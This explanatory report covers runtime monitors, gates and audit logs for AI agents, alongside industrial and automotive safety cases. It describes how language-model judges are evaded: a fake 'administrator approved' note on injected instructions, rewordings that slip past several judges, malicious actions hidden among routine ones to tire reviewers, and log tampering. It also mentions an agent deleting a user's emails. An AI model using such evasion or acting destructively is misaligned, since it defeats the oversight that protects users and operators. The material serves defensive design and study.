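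The best place for a check is usually as close to the resource as possible, provided the check still has the facts it needs. For the cap, that is a gate that holds the bank credentials and the company's list of recipients, perhaps backed by a cruder limit at the bank. For the data rule, it is the point where email leaves the company. A gate there has access to every message and address, but it still depends on a judge to recognise personal data.

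## How is a violation detected in time?

A check in the right place still fails if it finishes too late. The time needed to detect a violation, decide what to do and act on the decision has to be shorter than the time the hazard takes to cause harm:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

For the assistant's cap, the gate meets this condition by holding each payment until it has finished its calculation, so a slow gate is inconvenient but not unsafe. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to conversations. Its monitor looks for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules over several messages, none of which reveals the attempt on its own. In one mode, the monitor holds each reply in a private buffer until it has checked the exchange so far. In the other, it applies the same rules to a finished transcript, so it finds violations only after they have happened.

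Many hazards continue to develop while a monitor checks for a violation. A reactor keeps heating and a car keeps moving, so engineers in those industries specify the available time in the design.

### Timing budgets in plants and vehicles

Chemical plants and refineries use safety instrumented systems, which consist of sensors, logic and valves that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. Their time limit is called the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the protective function does not act. The protective system should respond within that period under worst-case conditions.

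A protective function has less time to act than the full period between a failure and the resulting harm, because it reacts only when a measurement reaches a set value, the trip point. The refining trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) therefore counts the available response time from the trip point, not from the original failure. Suppose a cooling failure would rupture a vessel after 90 seconds, and the pressure reaches the trip point after 50. The function then has 40 seconds to respond. If the sensor takes 5 seconds to register the pressure, the logic takes 1 and the valve takes 20 to close, 14 seconds remain.

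Those 14 seconds can disappear as the equipment ages. If deposits slow the valve to 35 seconds, the response takes 41 and the vessel ruptures, although every part still operates. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden recommends a design response time that, even after this growth, still fits within the process safety time at the end of the equipment's service period. Dearden also warns that the delay may not grow linearly, so equipment twice as old can have more than twice the delay. Engineers still disagree about the terms. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* calls the definition of process safety time only partially helpful for specifying equipment, and describes a draft document that adds a "maximum equipment response time".

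The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses a similar budget, the fault tolerant time interval. *The Importance of Time*, an engineering article from the chip maker Analog Devices, matches this interval to process safety time, and matches the standard's fault detection time interval to the time between a system's diagnostic tests. The delay between tests is easy to forget, but if a self-test runs once a second, a fault can exist for almost a second before the next test.

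A fast protective function must also work when the hazard arises. The process industry's standard for this is IEC 61511, which first appeared as IEC's *Functional safety* (2003) and has since changed. For functions that a plant rarely needs, it expresses reliability as the average probability of failure on demand. Safety integrity levels (SILs) divide the scale into tenfold bands: SIL 1 runs from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, SIL 2 from there down to 1 in 1,000, and so on to SIL 4. The designer works backwards from the accident rate that the company is prepared to tolerate:

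allowed probability of failure = tolerable accident rate / rate of demands

If cooling fails once in 5 years and the company tolerates one rupture from this cause in 1,000 years, the function can fail on at most 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 of demands, or one in 200, which puts it in SIL 2.

The same calculation gives a target failure rate for the assistant's gates. If the assistant proposes 50 over-cap payments a year and the company accepts one getting through every 20 years, the gate may fail once in 1,000 such proposals, which a simple arithmetic check could plausibly achieve. If the assistant also drafts 50 emails a year that would break the data rule, a judge that misses 10% of them lets five through. The comparison with SILs is loose, because a SIL also includes requirements for how engineers develop the function, and the standard uses failures per hour for functions in continuous use. Even so,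 a 10% miss rate is far higher than a plant would accept.

### Detection without a timely response

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from data the automated driving system recorded. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

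| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
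| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in path; emergency declared, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds, system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors picked up the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system took another 4.4 seconds to determine that she was in the vehicle's path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated objects of unknown type as stationary. The design also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

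Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. By a rough calculation from those limits and the recorded speeds, the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop in time. The system therefore had more than three seconds after first detecting the pedestrian to predict her path, but it needed longer.

The system was designed to then suppress braking for another second. Uber told investigators that it did this at the start of an emergency because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not warn the operator when the suppression began. When the suppression ended, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before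 the car struck her.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. A warning of 0.2 seconds was too short for even an attentive operator to act on, so the design relied on the operator to notice the hazard without a warning. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

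### What a monitor can watch

The Uber system monitored objects in its path, and most of the delay came before it determined that the pedestrian was there. Designers can often get earlier warning by monitoring something other than the constraint. Rushby distinguishes monitors for safety properties, for the assumptions behind the safety argument, and for anomalies.

Monitoring the constraint gives the most definite verdict, provided it is the right constraint. Rushby argues against monitoring the detailed requirements of individual software units, because developers of critical software test units so thoroughly that they usually meet those requirements. Problems tend to arise in the interactions between units. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed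 the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the "healthier" one couldn't send commands. The backup stayed off because the computers did not indicate that both had failed. Checking each computer against its own requirements would not have detected the problem, because the requirements themselves were wrong. A simple aircraft-level check, such as one for a minimum fuel level in the tanks feeding the engines, could have raised the alarm.

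Assumption monitors can give warning before anything goes wrong. The argument for the cap assumes that all the assistant's payments pass through the gate. The company can test this by comparing the bank's list of payments with the gate's list every few minutes. A payment that appears only on the bank's list may be small and harmless, but it means that another route to the money exists. Rushby notes that a broken assumption doesn't always signal imminent failure, so the response may range from a log entry to a repair. Some assumptions are hard to monitor. In the Boeing 777 incident described earlier, it wasn't feasible to check the assumption about accelerometers directly, because nobody can always tell a faulty sensor from a working one.

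An anomaly monitor compares the system with its own normal behaviour, such as the sequences of operations it performed in testing. Rushby prefers to build the model of normal behaviour from test runs, because a model derived from the program's code would include any bug already in it. These monitors can raise false alarms, because unusual behaviour is not always wrong. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were recovering from a severe upset when the display system measured a roll rate above 40 degrees per second. The roll rate was real, but the system's designers had considered such a rate implausible, so the system reset itself and the instruments went blank. For the assistant, a first payment to a new supplier at three in the morning is a good reason to ask the finance manager, but a poor reason to shut down all payments.

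### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

Nearly every safety case assumes that the system is inside its operating domain. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (version 1.1, July 2026), Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues set out how to show that an autonomous system can recognise the edge of that domain. They take perfect recognition to be impossible, so the developer must choose an approximation and justify it.

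Often no sensor measures the boundary directly, so the system needs a proxy. One of their examples is a car approved for rain up to a certain intensity. It has no rain gauge, but it has a sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. The wipers switch to their rapid setting at a lower intensity than the limit, so the car can treat rapid wiping as the boundary. The general test in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) is whether a system can estimate enough of its state, with adequate bounds on the uncertainty, to support the interventions required of it.

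The wiper example includes a margin, because the proxy triggers early. In another example, from Hawkins and colleagues, a drone may fly in winds under 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h, but it applies a simpler, stricter limit of 12 km/h. Margins allow for sensors that drift, average their readings or update infrequently. They are harder to set when the domain has gaps. For instance, a tumour-detection system trained on patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85 should not assess a patient of 55.

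The developer then has to examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and coming back in. In each, the system can recognize the boundary too early or too late (timeliness), or report a boundary that isn't there or miss one that is (accuracy). It can also keep its verdict for too short or too long a time, which Hawkins and colleagues call a failure of hysteresis. Hysteresis here means deliberately delaying the switch back. Without it, the verdict for a drone hovering near the limit in wind would flip repeatedly between "inside" and "outside", so it may be better to keep the verdict at "outside" for a minimum period. Because tests can only sample a complicated boundary, the guidance suggests adding simulation and analysis.

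Suppose the company tested the assistant's personal-data judge only on English emails. A language detector can serve as the proxy for whether a message is inside the tested domain. The gate can treat anything less than 95% English as outside, although the tests included some messages with more foreign text than that. Running the detector overnight would be too late. A thread that alternates between English and Polish would keep moving in and out of the domain, so once a thread has left, the gate could keep it outside until a person has read it.

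### When the monitor doesn't know

A monitor that can report only that a constraint holds or is violated must treat missing evidence as one or the other, usually without anyone noticing. Uber's system treated an unknown object as stationary, and therefore as harmless in most positions. On the A340, the lack of a report that both computers had failed counted as a sign that one was working. Ray scores actions from 0 (safe) to 1 (violation) and assigns a neutral 0.5 when a judge refuses or gives a malformed answer. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a gate that blocks only scores of 0.7 and above would let through every action for which the judge gave no valid answer.

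A third verdict, "unknown", avoids this. Each reading needs a time stamp and a maximum age, after which the monitor reports "unknown" instead of repeating the last value. If the gate can't check the next payment against the cap because its counter for the supplier is unavailable or its clock has stopped, it can hold the payment until the check is possible. This differs from a case where the evidence is complete but the outcome is still open. For example, if a payment has an hour to be confirmed and forty minutes have passed, the company has all the available facts and has to wait.

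An "unknown" verdict shouldn't always lead to a stop. Holding a payment is usually harmless, but blanking an aircraft's instruments over a doubtful reading is not. The designer has to choose the response for each constraint, and keeping "unknown" as a separate verdict makes that choice explicit.

### Judges that make mistakes

Even with complete evidence, a judge of meaning makes two kinds of error. Its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of violations that it passes. Because violations are rare, nearly all alarms can be false even when both rates are low.

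Suppose the assistant takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are violations, and the judge has a 1% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate. The judge catches 9 of the 10 violations but also flags 1% of the other 99,990 actions, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 acceptable actions.

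The company can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the judge flags an action, but then it misses more violations. By Ray's Theorem 2, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate. A method known since the 1930s achieves this rate by calculating how many times more likely the evidence about each action is if the action is a violation than if it is acceptable, then blocking the actions with the highest ratios first. No other rule using the same information can do better, including one that combines several judges.

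Better information can improve on that limit, but only if the judge is good enough to use it. Ray shows this with 123 pairs of byte-identical agent actions. In each pair, one action followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction in untrusted text returned by a tool. A judge that sees only the actions can only guess which one is unauthorised. When the judges also saw where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked 97% of the pairs correctly (counting ties as half), a 3-billion model ranked 56% correctly, and a 0.5-billion model stayed at 50%.

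Ray also compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The instructions comprised 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The chance that a judge scored a random attack above a random ordinary task ranged from 66% to 86%. Larger models were not reliably better, and after correction for multiple comparisons no judge significantly outperformed Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model that scored 81%. Some judges may still be better than others, because with so few items the test could typically detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The judges also saw the instructions without the surrounding history, and the strongest judges are now about a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model with full context could do. They do give a company reason to test a judge on its own violations before relying on it.

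Attackers can also target the judge. Ray added a short note to each of the 35 attack instructions claiming that an administrator had approved it. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The two Claude models missed slightly fewer attacks with the note, but the change was too small to be conclusive.

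### What a certificate promises

A company might want a guarantee that its judge misses no more than, say, 5% of violations. Conformal calibration, a statistical method that Ray applies to gates, can provide one without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. The company collects n known violations, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1) × 5%, rounded down

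With 99 known violations, k is 5. If the next violation is of the same kind as the 99, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them, so the chance that it scores below the threshold and goes undetected is at most 5 in 100.

At the 5% level, k rounds down to zero when there are fewer than 19 known violations, so the gate meets its target by blocking everything. This happened with all 23 of Ray's judges, because each calibration used only half of the 35 attacks. At a 10% target, the gate using Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks. At a 20% target, it missed 14% of attacks, but the upper confidence limit was 26%, too high to confirm that it met the target.

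Long tasks need more data. To keep the chance of any violation below 5% over 20 steps, the simplest method allows a 0.25% chance per step, and the company would then need at least 399 known violations to avoid blocking everything. It can get by with fewer if it calibrates on whole tasks, provided it has enough recorded tasks that resemble future ones.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration samples and future actions, so a particular gate and threshold could still miss 5% of violations or more. The guarantee fails if future violations differ from the collected ones, and attackers work to make them differ. Ray proves that it can be restored if someone establishes a small enough upper limit on how much an attacker can raise the miss rate. But experiments like the one with the administrator's note can't establish that limit, because testing attacks shows only the least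 an attacker can raise the miss rate, not the most.

### Why offline scores mislead

All these error rates come from judges scoring fixed lists of actions, but a working gate changes what the agent tries next. Ray gives a small proof that fixed scores cannot determine how well a gate will work. In it, two agents behave identically without a gate, and their actions get identical scores. After a block, one gives up, while the other may propose another violation. The second agent needs further blocks to stay safe, but no recording made without the gate can distinguish the two.

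Ray therefore reran a 7-billion-parameter agent through 949 AgentDojo tasks containing attacks, with and without gates. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced that to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions and cut task completion from 25% to 18%. It blocked 85% of actions in the office-work tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a gate. A lighter gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of actions, and 30 attacks succeeded, but the drop from 45 could be due to chance. In the 389-task rerun mentioned earlier, this lighter gate prevented 29 attacks but led to 22 others succeeding that had failed without it. Gemma-2-9B, which did well among the 23 judges on the fixed list, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of the three thresholds that Ray tried on two groups of tasks.

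The agent was small and solved few tasks, so the numbers won't carry over to a current agent. The method of rerunning an agent with the gate switched on should still carry over.

### Monitors that fail together

A second monitor helps only if it catches violations that the first one misses. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations, and the gate blocks an email if either judge flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss the same violation 1% of the time. But if they always miss the same violations, the combined miss rate is still 10%, and the second judge adds only false alarms. The company can't determine which case it is in from each judge's error rate alone.

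Ray's data suggest that language-model judges can fail together. For each of 34 selected attack goals, Ray chose the most effective of twelve rewordings. This raised the miss rate of a 32-billion-parameter judge by 45 points and that of a 70-billion-parameter judge by 64. With both judges, the increase was still 41 points, because a single rewording often got past both. Ray cautions that the sample was selected and that the result doesn't show that combining judges fails in general.

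Shared inputs are another common cause of failure. If a reactor's control system and its shutdown system read the same pressure sensor, a stuck sensor can both start an accident and hide it. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to look for common causes of failure at each level of the design, throughout the safety process. An agent's monitor has the same problem if it relies on the agent's own summary of what it did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends checking such summaries against the raw log of actions.

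Keeping monitors separate can be difficult in practice. The Volvo that Uber modified had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation disabled it in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but the car did contain a second detector that might have acted in time if someone had resolved the radar and braking conflicts.

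### Too many alarms

Companies often send a judge's alarms to a person, who can tell the real ones from the false. This works only while the person is paying attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C alarms, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further alarm, down to a floor of 20%:

reliability after n alarms = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

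Turan combined this with a judge's scores on 125 actions by coding agents. With C at 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was less tired when checking them. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. Under a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 routine actions gave the attack a 40% chance of approval. Under a policy that escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100.

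Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers of agents. The model also assumes that the reviewer works in one long sitting without rest. In the base-rate example, if one person with a capacity of 25 reviewed all 1,009 alarms this way, Turan's formula implies that they would recognise about two of the nine real violations. The system as a whole would then miss nearly 80% of violations, compared with 10% for the judge alone.

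Sending the judge fewer emails helps more than asking the reviewer to concentrate. Checking an address against the list of approved recipients needs no judgement, so the gate can pass every email to an approved address without sending it to the judge, and the reviewer sees only alarms about the rest. Turan's results also favour setting the judge's threshold by how many alarms a person can handle, and accepting that some violations will pass unreviewed.

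The company can measure whether its reviewer is still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in an agent's output, since approving one is direct evidence of failing oversight. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, because a falling rate may mean that they have stopped looking rather than that the agent has improved. For the assistant, the company could add a few drafts containing invented personal data to the review queue each week and count how many the reviewer stops. A later block would prevent any that the reviewer misses from being sent outside the company.

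## What must be recorded, and when does a log count as evidence?

The company can use its weekly count of planted drafts to spot a tiring reviewer only if somebody writes the counts down. Similarly, if a year passes without an over-cap payment, the company can tell only from a record whether the gate blocked fifty attempts, the assistant never proposed one, or somebody switched the gate off in March and the company was lucky.

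### One log, three uses

People consult a log for three purposes, and a log that is good for one can be useless for another.

Investigators use a log to reconstruct an incident. Suppose a supplier complains that an email from the assistant disclosed somebody's home address. The company wants to know what the assistant had read, how the draft changed and who approved it. Answering these questions takes a lot of detail about one run, but investigators can tolerate some gaps because they can also check inboxes and ask people what they remember. The NTSB's timeline of the Uber crash is a reconstruction of this kind.

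An auditor who uses a log to decide whether the system kept a constraint needs only a few facts about each action, but needs them for every action, because one missing record can reverse the verdict. To audit the spending cap, the auditor needs to know whom the assistant paid, how much and when, but not why.

The writer of a safety case uses a log to support a claim that usually covers the future as well as the past. A year without a recorded violation supports the claim about the cap reasonably well if the same version of the gate ran throughout, checked 4,000 payments and blocked 50. It hardly supports the claim if the log records only payments that went through normally, since a violation might not have been logged.

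### Five conditions for a verdict

*Auditable Agents* asks what must be true of an agent before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. It writes the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is "comply" or "violate", r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a separate condition.

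For s, the condition is action recoverability, which has two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the log records for those actions. Suppose the assistant makes 200 payments, and reconstructing each one takes five fields. If every entry holds only two of these, the time and the tool name, coverage is 100% but fidelity is 40%, and nobody can reconstruct any of the payments from the log.

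The context c depends on lifecycle coverage, meaning that the log shows the phases of a run and not just its successful steps. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of an agent that queries customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the first draft, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor then can't tell a routine email from a retry that got around the check. A missing approval entry could also mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but *Auditable Agents* treats it as an open problem.

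The verdict ν requires policy checkability, which means the log must hold enough information for somebody to decide mechanically whether the action broke the rule. For r, the condition is responsibility attribution, which requires a trail from the tool that acted back to the person who started the task. Finally, σ requires evidence integrity, without which the other four conditions are of little use.

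All five conditions are necessary, because each can fail while the other four hold. *Auditable Agents* does not prove that the five are sufficient, and it gives no guidance on how high a deployment should set its thresholds for coverage, fidelity and the rest. Its definition of auditability also omits the speed of detection, so an auditable system may still detect violations too late to prevent harm.

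### One missing field

Policy checkability allows three outcomes: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the log cannot settle the question. *Auditable Agents* proves a short proposition about the third. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let F̂(s) be the fields that the log preserves about step s. Then

if some f in F is missing from F̂(s) for every relevant step s, the rule is undecidable from the log

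For the cap, a workable record would contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 4182 | Whether entries are missing from the middle of the log |
| Recipient, with all accounts in one name merged | Northgate Supplies | Whose daily total the payment counts towards |
| Amount and currency | £400.00 | How much to add |
| Date and time, from a clock the assistant cannot set | Friday, 10:05 | Which day's total it counts towards |
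| Gate's decision | Allowed | Whether the proposal went any further |
| Bank's response | Paid | Whether money left the account |
| Version of the rule | 3 (£1,000 per calendar day) | Which limit and definitions applied |

Without the recipients, Friday's log shows three completed payments of £600, £300 and £500. If the first and third went to Northgate, it received £1,100 and the assistant broke the cap. If the second and third went to another supplier, Birch, then Northgate received £600, Birch received £800, and the assistant complied. The log is the same in both cases. Adding the model's full reasoning, the response time of every tool and 10,000 more payments in the same format would not show whether the assistant complied on Friday, unless one of those additions happened to identify the recipients. The bank's records would help, except where one supplier uses several accounts.

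*Auditable Agents* calls the proposition "not a deep result", since it follows from the paper's definition of a rule as decidable only when the log supplies every required field. That definition is slightly too strict for the cap. If a day's payments total £900, the assistant has kept the cap whoever received the money, and a single payment of £1,500 breaks it whoever the recipient was. Only the days in between are undecidable without the recipient field, though for a busy company that may be most days. The definition is also too lenient in one respect, because the proposition doesn't apply if even one relevant entry names its recipient, and that name doesn't show who received the other payments.

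The proposition is still a good guide to designing a log. Many developers record whatever their tools make easy and find out what is missing during an investigation. The company can instead write the audit query before the assistant goes live and run it on a day of trial payments. If the query can't return a verdict for that day, the log needs another field.

This works less well for the data rule, because *Auditable Agents* covers only structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. A program can use the log to check whether every email to an unapproved recipient went to the judge and scored below the threshold. But somebody has to read the email to find out whether the judge was right, so the company needs to keep a copy.

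### Append-only, hash-chained and signed logs

Suppose that the recipient field is back in place and Friday's log reads:

1. 10:02, Northgate, £700, paid
2. 10:05, Northgate, £400, paid
3. 10:09, Birch, £250, paid

The log shows that Northgate received £1,100, which means the gate failed. Someone who wants to hide this could change £400 to £200 in the log. Whether anyone notices depends on how the company protects the log. *Auditable Agents* ranks the ways to protect it from 0 to 3.

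At level 0, the log is an ordinary database table or text file, and an edit leaves no trace. At level 1, the store is append-only, meaning it accepts new entries but blocks attempts to delete or reorder old ones. The contents of the entries are not linked mathematically, so the protection depends entirely on the software and the people who administer it.

At level 2, a hash chain links the entries. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The gate computes

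h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Each fingerprint depends on everything before it. If £400 is changed to £200, the second entry no longer produces h₂, and the mismatch carries through to h₃. An auditor who wrote down h₃ on Friday evening can detect the change on Monday by recomputing the chain. But anyone who can edit the entries can probably edit the fingerprints too, and a forger who recalculates h₂ and h₃ gets a consistent chain. The hash chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else holds a copy of a recent fingerprint.

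Level 3 adds digital signatures. The gate signs each fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the private key can no longer rebuild the chain. *Auditable Agents* describes this level as allowing outsiders to verify a log without relying on the system that produced it. They can detect changes made after signing by someone without the private key, but whoever controls that key can still sign a different history. Neither the assistant nor the staff who are responsible for the cap should therefore be able to use it freely.

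Even a signed chain can be incomplete or wrong. If somebody cuts off entries 2 and 3, the remaining entry still has a valid fingerprint and signature, and only a later fingerprint or a count held elsewhere would reveal the cut. If the gate misread the amount and recorded £40, the signature protects the wrong figure. A signature also can't reveal changes made before signing, so if the company signs its whole archive in December, that doesn't show whether anyone altered it in March.

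None of these methods can show that the log is complete. If the gate had never written an entry for the £400 payment, the chain would link Northgate's £700 entry directly to Birch's £250 entry. Every fingerprint, signature and sequence number would still be correct, and the log would show a total of £700 for Northgate that day.

Evidence that a log is complete has to come from how the gate works and from records that someone else keeps. The gate can write an entry before it releases a payment, and hold the payment if the write fails. Databases also write the log entry first so that they can recover from crashes. When the bank responds, the gate adds a second entry with the result. An entry without a result then marks a payment whose outcome is unknown, which the confirmation rule is meant to catch. This covers only payments that pass through the gate. To find others, the company can compare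 the log with the bank's list, as described earlier. If the bank shows three payments on Friday and the log shows two, the log is incomplete, even if its signatures are valid.

### Checking a trace against its specification

Given a log with the right fields, a program can do much of the audit. Besanson defines when a trace T, the ordered record of a run, corresponds to a specification Σ, which includes the list of constraints with the fields that SARC requires. Each entry in the trace holds the state before the action, the action, the state after it, the reward, any observation, the constraints that the system evaluated with their outcomes, and the chain of people and agents behind the action. T corresponds to Σ if every entry passes four checks:

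- Coverage: the system evaluated every constraint that applied to the action. A payment must show a result for the cap.
- Placement: it evaluated each constraint at a point suited to its class. For the cap, an instruction in the prompt is not enough.
- Outcome: wherever a constraint fired, the recorded response is the one in the specification. If the cap fired, the entry must show a block.
- Attribution: the entry identifies a chain of people and agents who together had the authority to act.

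The checking work grows in proportion to |T| × |C|, the number of entries times the number of constraints, as long as each check takes a bounded time. For 10,000 actions and three constraints, that is 30,000 combinations, which a computer can handle easily. An outsider can run the checker because it doesn't need access to the model, its prompts or its developers. Besanson wrote such a checker in Python and ran it on every SARC trace from the purchasing simulation.

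A trace can pass all four checks even though the system broke its rules, because none of the checks recalculates the cap. If the gate's counter was wrong and the gate recorded "within the limit" for Northgate's second payment, the entry shows that the system evaluated the cap in the right place and that the cap didn't fire. To catch this error, an auditor must add up the payments independently.

The definition also covers only entries that exist. Taken literally, an empty trace corresponds to every specification, because it has no entries that could fail a check. Besanson therefore limits the claim to recorded actions and separately requires that no action can bypass the enforcement points. Someone has to verify that second requirement by inspecting how the system is built.

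### What the experiments show

*Auditable Agents* supports its case with three studies, all using tools its authors built. None runs a complete audit of a single deployed system.

A scanner searched the code of six open-source agent projects for security weaknesses. It reported 617 and classed 269 of them as critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The argument is that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible but indirect, since the scanner did not measure whether anyone could audit the projects. Some of them, such as the simulated town of *Generative Agents*, are research prototypes, which would not be expected to keep audit records.

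The 617 findings are also better read as things to investigate than as defects. The scanner placed 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, it produced 680 findings, and an automatic filter classed 615 of those as probable false alarms. Most of the 615 reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions, so the proportion may not carry over to the six projects.

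Aegis is a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks each one against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. This is good evidence that speed is no reason to do without a protected log.

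Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These figures are weaker evidence. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, which they are not, a system that misses about 6% of attacks could still block all of them. At a 1.2% false-alarm rate, the assistant's 100,000 actions would produce about 1,200 false alarms, a burden similar to that of the judge in the earlier base-rate example.

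The remaining study is about what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. As each agent in a team writes, the study's method slightly biases the agent's word choice in a pattern tied to a secret key. Someone who holds the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage of the final text. With teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the correct agent.

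In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, the score fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. This result is hard to interpret because picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the test used a stricter measure than simple accuracy. The method also has to be switched on before the incident. It identifies who wrote the text, not what the agents did, so it might show which agent drafted a leaked email but not that the £400 left the account. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that such recovery can't check a rule or repair an altered record.

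### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets record-keeping duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. The main rule, Article 12, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its release, and to monitoring of its operation by the organisation that uses it.

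Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For everything else, the developer decides which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention protection against tampering either, so a log could plausibly comply with it and still be insufficient to determine whether a particular constraint was violated.

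Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers must keep a system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Under *Article 26*, the same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control.

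None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The bill-paying assistant would probably not count as high-risk, in which case the company has to decide for itself what to log.

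UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, requires a recorder that stores a time-stamped entry when, for example, the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. The manufacturer must protect the stored data against manipulation. These entries help establish whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment. They would not explain why a system kept misclassifying a pedestrian. For that, investigators need perception data like the data the NTSB obtained in the Uber case.

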